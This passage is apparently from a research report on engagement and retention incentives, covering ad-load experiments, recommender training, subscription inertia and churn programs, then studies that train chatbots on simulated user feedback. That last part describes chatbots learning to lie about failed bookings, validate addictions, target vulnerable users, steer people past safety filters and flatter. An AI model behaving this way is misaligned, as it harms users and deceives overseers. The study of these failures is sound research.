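These effects built up slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and 0.07% by the end. A test lasting a month or two could have understated the response by a factor of three.

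People reacted mainly by coming back less. About 42% of the lost listening came from active listeners tuning in on fewer days, 40% from people who did not listen at all that month, and only 18% from shorter listening on the days people tuned in. Goli and colleagues suggest that something like a commute often determines how long people listen once they have started. A company that tracked only session length would have missed most of the decline, which supports Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to look at how many people come as well as how long they stay.

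The long-run effect on listening is three times the first-month effect, but it is still small. Suppose Pandora plays 10% more ads per hour. On the first-month estimate, people listen 0.2% less and hear 9.8% more ads in total. On the long-run estimate, they listen 0.7% less and hear 9.2% more. If the price per ad stays the same, the extra ads still raise revenue on the long-run estimate, by only slightly less. Goli and colleagues do not discuss what Pandora should have done, because their agreement with the company excludes policy implications.

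Each additional ad per hour on Pandora raised the share of people who had stopped listening by 0.34 percentage points, but it also raised the share paying $4.99 a month for the ad-free version by 0.14 points. Pandora could therefore gain subscribers by making its free version more annoying. OpenAI has a similar incentive with ChatGPT's ad-free plans, and if it measured success by the number of paying subscribers, annoying free users into subscribing would count as a success.

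The experiment did not measure users' welfare apart from their use of Pandora. The drop in listening shows that ads made Pandora less attractive, but it doesn't show how much people minded the ads or what they did instead of listening.

The study also shows how badly a company can misjudge the effects of ads without an experiment. When Goli and colleagues applied standard statistical methods to the control group alone, they overestimated the effect of ads on listening hours, in one comparison by a factor of about three. One likely reason is that people who listen for many hours use up the ads aimed at them and so hear fewer ads per hour. Their heavy listening then looks like a result of hearing fewer ads, when it is actually the cause. The same methods also suggested that more ads reduced subscriptions, when in fact they increased them. Analyses of chatbot logs could easily go wrong in the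 same way, since an assistant may treat its heaviest users differently from other users.

### Facebook users barely react to the number of ads

In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension that hid most ads for one group. This cut the share of ads in what that group saw by 82%. Over six weeks, their time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or about 40 seconds a day, and the increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It was no larger over 19 weeks.

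That works out to a 0.07% change in time for each 1% change in ads, the same as Pandora's long-run figure, although an alternative calculation gives 0.16%. The participants all joined through an ad on Facebook, so they may mind ads less than most people.

Relevance mattered more, at least after a while. For another group, the extension replaced ads with ones that Facebook had chosen for other people. This had no clear effect on use in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks it reduced time on Facebook by 13%. As in Google's experiments, people gradually learned what to expect from the ads, and a short test would have missed the effect.

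Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked participants how much money they would want to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Neither hiding the ads nor making them less relevant changed that amount measurably, but there were so few participants that only a large change would have been detectable.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) studied nearly the same question on a much larger scale in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a small random group of accounts almost free of ads, and by 2022 the group made up 0.5% of its users. The researchers surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads in 13 countries. They offered each person a random amount, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a small random share of the choices. Five of the study's seven authors worked at Meta during the research.

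People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who didn't. Yet the median payment they would accept to give up Facebook was $31.04, compared with $31.95 for people without ads, a difference well within the margin of error. The study had a good chance of detecting a gap of 10% or more. Ads therefore reduced the time people spent on Facebook without making it measurably less valuable to them, which is a good reason not to treat time spent as a measure of welfare.

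The payment people want for staying away comes closer to measuring welfare than hours do. But in the return model it should roughly track v + h + c − a, so habit and a lack of friends to turn to raise it just as real value does. The survey also appeared in Facebook's news feed, so anyone whom ads had already driven away would not have seen it.

Facebook's ads may do little harm, or they may do harm that neither measure detects. Either way, a year of data on return visits would give Facebook little reason to show fewer ads.

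### Training a recommender on what happens later

Google and Pandora measured results over a longer period. Spotify and Kuaishou also planned over a longer period, using systems that account for later visits when choosing what to show.

Spotify's old system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to play straight away. However, the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a replacement that scores each show as

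(increase in the chance of a listen today) × (1 + γ × extra days of listening later)

The first factor compares the user's chance of playing the show with and without the recommendation. In the second factor, the 1 stands for today's listen. The extra days are how many more days the user will probably play the show if they listen today than if they don't. As before, γ sets how much the future counts.

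Suppose a user would play neither of two shows without a recommendation. If recommended, a celebrity interview has a 10% chance of being tried and would lead to one further day of listening, while a language course has a 6% chance and would lead to four. With γ = 1, the interview scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20 and the course scores 0.06 × (1 + 4) = 0.30. The new system therefore recommends the course, whereas the old one would have recommended the interview.

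In one live test, the new method raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. In a larger test, overall podcast listening rose, so the recommended shows were not simply replacing other podcasts. Spotify now uses the method for hundreds of millions of listeners.

Anderson and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which of a chatbot's many replies helped. Spotify also found a way around this problem for its recommendations. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of app use to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health, so Spotify tracks only later listening to the recommended show. In their illustrative offline experiments, this approach cut the amount of data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. It would be harder to copy for an assistant, because people seldom return to a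 particular reply as they do to a podcast.

Spotify inferred satisfaction from listening. Maystre and colleagues hypothesize that lasting habits are linked to satisfaction. This is plausible, since someone who has played a show on thirty different days has had many chances to stop. The reward counts days rather than minutes, so keeping someone listening for a third hour adds nothing to it. But a daily show that worsens listeners' anxiety would score as well as a language course if listeners played both equally often.

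Kuaishou trained its video recommender directly on how soon people came back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, Reinforcement Learning for User Retention (RLUR). Whenever a user requests more videos, eight models predict the user's reactions to each candidate, such as watching it for long, liking it or commenting on it. RLUR sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest combined scores.

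The reward for retention arrives late. It is zero during a visit, and only when the user reopens the app does the system find out how long they stayed away. If T₁ is the gap after the first visit, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on, training tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, the method has an effective horizon of about twenty visits. It does not discount between requests within a visit, so it attributes the gap before the next visit equally to the first videos and the last.

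These gaps are noisy, since a holiday or a big news story can bring people back sooner whatever they watched. RLUR therefore divides each gap by its predicted length. If the prediction was twenty hours and the user returns after ten, the score is 0.5, and lower is better. Cai and colleagues also trained separate versions for frequent and infrequent visitors, because frequent visitors would otherwise have dominated the training. Because the system would learn slowly from a signal that takes hours or days to arrive, they added an immediate reward for watch time, likes, comments and similar activity, with the same nominal weight as return time. This means RLUR does not optimize for retention alone.

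In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, users returned after an average of 1.96 days with a basic version of RLUR that looked several visits ahead, compared with 2.00 days with a version that counted only the next return. Cai and colleagues then tested the full method on live users against Kuaishou's older way of setting the weights. RLUR raised app opens by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and day-7 retention by 0.063%. The gains took about 100 days to level off. They are small, but a 0.2% increase adds 200,000 people a day for every 100 million daily users.

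All four outcomes count people opening the app. Cai and colleagues say retention reflects satisfaction, but they report nothing about regret, sleep or what people thought of their time on Kuaishou. Either better videos or a stronger compulsion to check the phone would produce these numbers. At Spotify, the longer horizon corrected the old system's known tendency to favour shows people tried once and dropped. Cai and colleagues identify no comparable harm to users that RLUR removed.

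### Noticing the harm and being able to respond

In the experiments where a longer horizon helped, users could notice what was wrong and respond in a way that showed up in the company's figures. Someone who clicks on a bad ad finds out within seconds that it was a waste of time, and clicks less in future. People easily notice when their phone buzzes too often. A Spotify user who is bored by a podcast doesn't play the next episode. Users didn't need to know what the company had changed in order to respond. Pandora phased in its new ad loads over six weeks, and people still gradually listened less.

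A longer test helps users only if they change their behaviour when they notice a problem. Facebook's users can see the ads, but most put up with them, so a longer test gives the company little reason to change.

Some faults of AI assistants meet both conditions. A programmer whose code won't run knows it within minutes and can try a rival assistant that afternoon. People also notice padded answers, constant follow-up questions and ads in the middle of a conversation. For faults like these, measuring return rates over many months should help users, and Pandora's experience suggests that a four-week test would understate how much people mind them.

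Bad advice about a marriage and slowly growing dependence are different, because people may never trace the harm to the assistant. Even people who know they get little out of a product may keep paying for it if the subscription renews automatically and cancelling takes effort.

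## Subscription and churn-reduction programs: retention from inertia and obstacles

When a subscription renews by default, a company can keep collecting fees from people who no longer want the product. Economists have measured how much companies gain from the difficulty of leaving (c in the return model) and how attempts to exploit it go wrong.

### What forgotten subscriptions are worth

A company's payment records don't distinguish contented subscribers from forgetful ones, because both pay. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) addressed this problem by studying subscribers whose payment cards were replaced after expiring or going missing. A replacement card usually has a new expiry date and security code, so the subscriber has to enter the details again. That month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. In the records of a large American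 card network, retention dropped sharply in the replacement month at all ten services they studied.

Einav and colleagues then fitted two models to the data. In the first, subscribers have a probability λ each month of actively considering whether the service is still worth its price, and otherwise they just keep paying. The average λ was 0.18, which means one active decision every five or six months, and it ranged from 0.04 to 0.50 across the services. Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% over what the services would have earned if everyone had cancelled as soon as the service stopped being worth its price. The increase was 14% at one service and more than 200% at another. At a service with the average increase, nearly half of revenue came from months that an attentive customer would not have paid for.

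The second model assumes that people pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, and it gives an average revenue increase of 120%. The card data can't show which model is right, though Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more. In either model, requiring companies to ask for an active renewal every six months would remove a little under half of the excess revenue.

A lapse after a card change doesn't prove that the person had stopped wanting the service. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the 25-month study. A larger limitation is that the estimates don't account for who chooses to subscribe in the first place. People who know they forget to cancel may refuse to sign up, and a study of existing subscribers excludes them.

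### Automatic renewal and the people who never sign up

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, did observe them. In 2018 a large European newspaper offered trial subscriptions to readers who had reached its paywall. It randomly assigned readers either a trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled or one that ended unless they renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. The main analysis follows about 1.4 million readers for 20 months after the trial.

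Readers offered automatic renewal were 35% less likely than those not offered it to take out any subscription during the trial period. Those who did subscribe tended to stay, so the automatic-renewal group spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed for several months afterwards. The difference shrank as people got around to cancelling, and after about a year it had reversed. Over the whole period, 23% fewer people in the automatic-renewal group subscribed.

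Subscribers retained through automatic renewal did not read much. Miller and colleagues looked at people who were still subscribed after the two-week €0.99 trial. Half of the 85 whose subscriptions had renewed automatically did not visit the site in the next two weeks, whereas 91% of the 75 who had chosen to renew did visit. The difference is large, although both groups were small.

Miller and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which unwilling subscribers left, that someone who wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At the newspaper's prices (€19.99 for each of the first two months, then €34.99), a reader who meant to drop a free trial would pay about €175 on average before cancelling. According to the main model, a little under half of readers are this inert. But about nine in ten of them know this, which is why so many turned the offer down.

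The value of automatic renewal to the newspaper depended on whether it wanted more subscribers or more revenue. Cumulative revenue was about 2.5 cents higher with automatic renewal per reader who saw the offer, on an average of 29 cents, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Miller and colleagues also simulated sending each reader whichever offer suited the newspaper's goal. The newspaper would have the most subscribers after the trial if it offered automatic renewal to a small minority of readers, and the most revenue if it offered it to a large majority.

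An analyst who looked only at people who took the trial could easily have missed the damage, because that group leaves out everyone the offer put off. Within it, the share who stayed as paying subscribers for at least a month was thirteen times as high with automatic renewal.

These results weaken the case that companies can profit from inertia without any downside, at least when customers can anticipate the renewal. The newspaper's readers already knew the product from reading free articles, and the newspaper told them in the offer that the subscription would renew. Terms that are harder to notice would probably deter fewer people.

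### Amazon's cancellation pages

Automatic renewal relies on customers doing nothing. A company can also obstruct customers who try to cancel. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for fast delivery and video. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their informed consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel.

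Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. According to the FTC's complaint, it consisted of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Once members found where to start, they had to get past reminders of their benefits and offers of other payment plans before they could cancel. Amazon simplified the process in 2023, shortly before the lawsuit.

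The company settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, so no jury decided whether the cancellation design was illegal. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to make cancelling easy.

The FTC estimated that about 35 million customers were affected, so the total is about $71 each, or just under five months of Prime at $14.99 a month. A design that kept people subscribed for longer than that could have brought in more than it cost, although the total covers unwanted enrolments as well as obstructed cancellations. Most companies are also far from certain to be sued.

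### How a churn program works

Many companies try to keep customers by making them an offer. In a reactive program, the company proposes a discount when someone asks to cancel, while in a proactive program it tries to reach customers before they ask. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps of a proactive program: predict who is at risk and why, decide whom to contact, when and with what offer, and compare the results with those of a random group that the company didn't contact.

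Researchers have studied prediction more than any other step, and it is still not very accurate. In one tournament of prediction methods, the tenth of customers with the highest risk scores were about twice as likely to leave as the average customer. But average churn was only about 2%, so if a company sent this whole group a discount, roughly 96% of the recipients would be people who were going to stay anyway.

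Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle whom to contact. What the company needs to know is the difference the contact makes, which marketers call **uplift**:

uplift = P(leaves if left alone) − P(leaves if contacted)

Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of leaving, and no offer would change that. Ben has a 12% chance, which a discount would cut to 7%. Carla has a 5% chance because she never thinks about her bill, and a phone call about it would raise that to 9%. A company that ranks customers by risk would contact Ana first, but her uplift, the amount by which contact reduces her chance of leaving, is zero. Uplift is 5 points for Ben and minus 4 for Carla. If each customer has a lifetime value of $100, contacting Ben is worth $5 before the cost of the discount, and contacting Carla loses $4.

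The company can't observe the same customer both with and without the call, so it runs a pilot on a random sample of its customers, as Instagram did with its notifications. It estimates how uplift varies with traits such as age and past use, then applies those estimates to everyone else.

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used data from two field experiments to simulate two ways of choosing which customers to contact: by their sensitivity to a retention offer or by their risk of leaving. In one experiment, a North American membership organization added a gift to its renewal letter. In the other, a Middle Eastern phone company texted customers an offer of extra credit. The customers most likely to leave were often not the ones an offer could keep, and in some cases contacting the customers at highest risk increased churn. In the simulation, targeting by sensitivity reduced churn by 4.1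 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting by risk, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*.

### When good advice drove customers away

The clearest example of a retention program backfiring comes from a South American phone company. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) describe an experiment they ran with the company on 64,147 customers who were spending far more than their plans included. Their plans averaged about $38 a month, but they were paying about $114 in total because they bought extra credit. The company phoned 54,089 of them and recommended a plan with a higher monthly fee that would have cost them less overall. Customers who accepted also got $15 of credit a month for three months. The company did not call the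 other 10,058.

Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers the company had tried to help left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. That is about 1,900 extra departures, while only 828 people accepted the offer.

As with the newspaper, the campaign misleadingly looks successful if we count only the customers who accepted. Of those, 5.9% left, a slightly lower rate than in the control group.

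Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the call broke customers' inertia and drew their attention to what they had been paying. Even those who rejected the offer, and so got no credit, were more likely than the control group to change plans afterwards (8.2% against 6.5%). The increase in churn was also larger among people whose spending was erratic or falling. Contact from the company probably didn't cause the increase by itself, because another of its campaigns, which texted customers an offer of a discounted handset in return for an 18-month contract, had no significant effect on churn among those who declined. But a text is less intrusive than a call, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

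The study doesn't show whether the people who left found a better deal. The advice would have saved customers money, but a company that judged it by an A/B test on churn alone would have rejected it. A campaign limited to customers with steady spending and modest extra charges might have passed that test. Their churn was 8.1% with the call and 8.8% without it, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

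Some programs do work. In the randomized trial reported in *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a proactive campaign raised the lifetime value of likely leavers by 2.1%. When the company also put their friends on the list to call, the gain was 6.4%, and the likely leavers' chance of leaving fell by a further 1.3 percentage points. They seem to have taken a cue from their friends rather than responded to a better service.

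*Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* describes retention that comes from something closer to real usefulness. A cloud computing provider taught 366 of its 2,673 new customers how to use the basic features. This halved the number of them who left in the first week, and they asked about a fifth fewer questions.

### What an assistant could reproduce

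None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so what follows is inference from older industries.

A chatbot subscription that renews automatically should benefit from customers' forgetfulness much as a newspaper subscription does. Whether forgetful customers count as retained depends on the company's measure, since someone who has forgotten a subscription is still a subscriber but not a weekly user. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues call such customers the "walking dead" and advise companies to track activity as well as renewals. For this problem, rewarding return visits is safer than rewarding renewals.

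Memory makes it harder to switch assistants. After a year of conversations, an assistant may have stored a user's medications, the history of a custody dispute and the way their boss likes reports written. A rival starts with none of this. If explaining everything again would take five hours, and the rival would save the user twenty minutes a month, the user would need 15 months to recover the time spent switching. The first company can therefore keep this user even though its assistant is twenty minutes a month slower. The time needed to explain everything again also grows with use, so switching is hardest for the longest-standing customers.

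But memory also makes the answers better, which is a good reason to stay. A company could estimate how much of memory's effect on retention is lock-in by giving a random half of its users an easy way to take their stored history to a competitor. If more users left from that half than from the other, the difference would roughly measure how many had been staying because their history was hard to move.

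The newspaper's readers could protect themselves from automatic renewal by not signing up, because the offer included the renewal terms. Someone signing up for an assistant sees the price but is unlikely to think about how hard it will be to leave after a thousand conversations. That difficulty would therefore deter fewer people from signing up than automatic renewal did.

Personal attachment could similarly keep users from leaving. Amazon could only remind members of their delivery benefits, but an assistant could bring up what a user told it when their father died. Some companion apps already make emotional appeals when a user just says goodbye.

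An assistant could also run an entire churn-reduction program inside the conversation. It could detect signs that a user might leave, such as shorter messages or a question about a competitor, then try different replies and learn which ones keep which people. If lonely people responded most strongly to personal appeals, the assistant would make more of those appeals to them.

The phone company lost customers by telling them about a plan that would have saved them money. An assistant trained on retention might also learn not to mention that the free version would be enough, or that the user hasn't needed the paid features since spring. These omissions would be much harder to detect than a guilt trip, because a transcript doesn't show the advice an assistant left out.

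## Training experiments with simulated users

An experiment that might teach a chatbot to encourage drug use would be hard to justify on real patients. Researchers have therefore trained language models on the reactions of simulated users, which are other language models told to play a person. These experiments can show whether a model learns to flatter or manipulate users when training rewards it for doing so. But most reward approval within a single conversation, and none measures whether a real person came back the following week.

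### Rewarding approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They used it as a chatbot in four settings: therapy, booking, personal advice and politics.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to a new set of simulated users. A language model playing the user, usually another copy of Llama, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations gave ten of each. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like those in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely. The updated chatbot went into the next round, and training continued until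 the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling or violent anger and hoped to hear that giving in was fine, and the chatbot learned to tell them so. One invented user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

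In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that. They gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk them out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

Users in the advice setting were undecided about something risky, such as trying a cigarette or skipping their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. This resembles Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, since the chatbot gained by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to be rewarded like this.

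In the political setting, the chatbot guessed each user's opinions from their question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which are small by current standards (the largest has 27 billion parameters). A stronger model might be better at working out what each user will reward, but it may also have had more thorough safety training.

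The researchers chose situations in which harmful replies would earn high ratings, so the experiment can't show how often real feedback rewards harm. It does show that the original safety training gave little protection, because the chatbot learned to give harmful replies even though the algorithm could only reinforce ones it happened to produce by chance.

### Targeting 2% of users

At first, every therapy user rewarded encouragement, which was also unrealistic because many people in treatment would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into a vulnerable group that rewarded encouragement and a larger group that rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, much like a commercial assistant's memory. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

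Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average satisfaction scores or a small random sample of transcripts would hardly reveal this.

A simple calculation shows why the notes matter. Suppose a harmful reply earns g more than a good reply from a vulnerable user, and l less from anyone else. If the chatbot's information implies a probability p that the user is vulnerable, the harmful reply earns more on average when

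pg > (1 − p)l

With no information beyond the 2% base rate, g would have to exceed 49 times l. If the notes raise p to 90%, g only has to exceed one ninth of l. Better information about users can therefore make harmful behaviour yield a net gain even when vulnerable users are rare.

The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users from notes that didn't mention gullibility. In another version, half the users were vulnerable, and the only difference in the notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the targeting faster than it had with the original notes. In a real product, the signal could be anything that tends to accompany vulnerability, such as sending messages at four in the morning.

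The chatbot could also identify vulnerable users without any notes, from how they responded. When both groups opened their conversations identically, it ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Harmful behavior in that 20% didn't maximize the chatbot's reward, but it still harmed people who would have preferred good advice.

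Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write down its reasons before replying. One invented user was three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. The chatbot wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", then told him to take a small dose. Nothing in its training had rewarded return visits. This is weak evidence of a motive, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to keep looking for deeper reasons, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its reply. More often, the chatbot justified harmful advice as good for the user.

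### Why the remedies failed

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this filter. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

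The new behaviour would also be harder to catch by measuring over a longer period. A traveller with a ticket that doesn't exist finds out at the airport and may stop using the chatbot, but someone who decides to stay at home has no reason to suspect anything.

The filter missed much of this steering, although it had instructions to look for hidden errors. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that passed and still produced plainly harmful replies.

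Standard tests also gave little warning. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether the model's feedback on a poem or an argument is kinder when the user claims to have written it. Training on user approval often left scores on these tests, and on a test for toxic language, almost unchanged. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety examples even improved the scores, although the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy. To find the problem, a company would have to test the model on the kinds of users and situations it had encountered in training.

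### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) used a milder reward, closer to ordinary commerce. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training made the winning version more likely. In the more successful of two methods, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

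The table shows the results of this method on 1,024 new items per setting. A win rate of 50% would mean that the simulated audience liked the trained model no more than the original.

| Setting and harm | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with the harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
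| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The trained models made false claims even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. Some of these claims were small but clear. One model described a watch case as silicone, although the product information didn't give the material. Another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80.

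These results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in misrepresentation that the summary reports together come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches, or about one extra pitch in the whole test. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in success, while Llama's social media posts became more successful and more accurate.

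The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, income and education, instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

In a test with real people, sales pitches from the trained Llama model beat those from the original model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% predicted by the simulated audience. But participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They never received a product and found that a claim about it was false, such as a watch case being silicone, so the test couldn't show whether they would have bought from the same seller again.

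### Rewarding longer conversations

In Williams and colleagues' main experiments, conversations lasted one or two turns. They also tried planning horizons of up to ten steps, because theory suggests that longer horizons should make manipulation more rewarding. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase compared with horizons of one or two steps. They blame the training method, which seems plausible. The result doesn't confirm the theory or show that long horizons are safe.

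By 2026, training chatbots over a longer horizon worked well enough to change conversations with real people. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Tencent trained a chatbot to keep a simulated user talking. They built the simulated user from millions of real conversations with characters in an online game. After each chatbot reply, the simulated user predicts the probability P that the user will end the conversation. At the start of training, the chatbot's immediate reward is 1 − 2P, or zero if P is at least one half. The simulated user then gradually becomes harder to please.

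The training method also tries out several ways the conversation could continue. It looks about five exchanges ahead at the start and less far as the conversation approaches its limit of ten. The total reward for a reply is

0.3 × (immediate reward) + 0.7 × (average reward at the ends of the continuations)

Suppose a joke has an immediate reward of 0.9 but its continuations average 0.4, for a total of 0.55. A personal question with an immediate reward of 0.7 and continuations that average 0.8 has a total of 0.77, so training favours the question.

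Simulated conversations lengthened from 3.91 exchanges to 5.23, compared with 4.11 for a standard method without this lookahead. With five hired human testers, the average rose from 4.53 exchanges to 4.95, a gain of 9% compared with 34% in simulation. The testers did not find the new chatbot more engaging, giving it an average rating of 2.77 out of 4, compared with 2.79 before.

An example in the paper shows how looking ahead can prolong a conversation. A user says they wish the world would blow up tomorrow. The chatbot trained without lookahead jokes about watching the fireworks and later claims to have written down the user's office address. The user asks where the office is, then leaves. The chatbot trained with lookahead asks what happened and eventually offers tips for getting through the workday. Its first reply has a higher predicted risk of making the user leave, but the conversation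 lasts longer. Peng and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, dependence or user welfare. Their chatbot also learned to prolong a single conversation, which is engagement rather than retention.

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) reports gains in "certified retention", a score that combines staying on topic, avoiding repetition and predicted laughter from a simulated audience. The score doesn't measure whether users return, and every test conversation ran for ten turns, so nobody could leave early.

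The study is more useful as a warning about simulated reactions. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by nearly 600, from a very low base. Laughter from the other speaker also raised the score. Larson removed laughter from the text before scoring it, but a few emoji still raised the score. Larson found these weaknesses by testing for them, and the trained model did not appear to exploit them.

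In Larson's final training run, the combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but the humour part rose by only 0.009, short of the 0.015 target. Most of the gain probably came from fewer conversations scoring zero for basic faults. A company that combined predicted return visits with other measures could similarly see its score rise while hardly any more users returned.

### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

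Training on real people's ratings can also increase flattery, though much less than in Williams and colleagues' simulations. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ratings from 1,500 people. Two years later, 530 of them returned and compared the trained models with the original without knowing which was which. On ten-point scales, the trained models scored about 0.5 points higher for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants preferred them and said they would pay 33 to 43 cents more a week for them.

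But more useful responses also got higher ratings. Each extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.3 points for each extra point of sycophancy. A company that trains on such ratings would reward both.

Sycophancy can begin before this kind of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines three families of open models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Sycophancy appeared to arise mainly while the models were learning to predict text and imitate example answers, before they were trained on preferences. Removing user ratings therefore wouldn't necessarily remove flattery. We can't infer from this result what would happen if a company trained its models specifically to bring users back.

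Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. Overall, these simulated participants ranked the models in the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individual preferences poorly. After holding their own conversations with the models, they picked the person's favourite of four 32% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Reading the person's actual conversations raised this to 40%. For comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated participants also cared less than real people about whether a chatbot acted like a friend, so experiments that train on their choices could understate how much real users' choices would push a chatbot to seek relationships with them.

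Simulated users may also understate the reward for flattery. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated reactions in logged conversations. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back when the assistant had challenged their position, and 8.2% when it had agreed with them. One simulated user based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected to responses it judged wrong, even when they supported the position it was supposed to hold. Training on its reactions would give an assistant less incentive to avoid disagreement than training on real people's reactions. Simulated users based on another GPT model and two Claude models responded to disagreement more like real people, but pushed back too often overall.

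Simulated users are particularly unreliable at imitating people who leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The simulated messages were fairly accurate for people who eventually bought. For those who didn't, the model wrote questions about the price where the real customers had said they were busy. Its messages for this group showed resistance 13.5% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the real messages, and interest in weighing up the purchase 40.1% of the time, compared with 21.9%.

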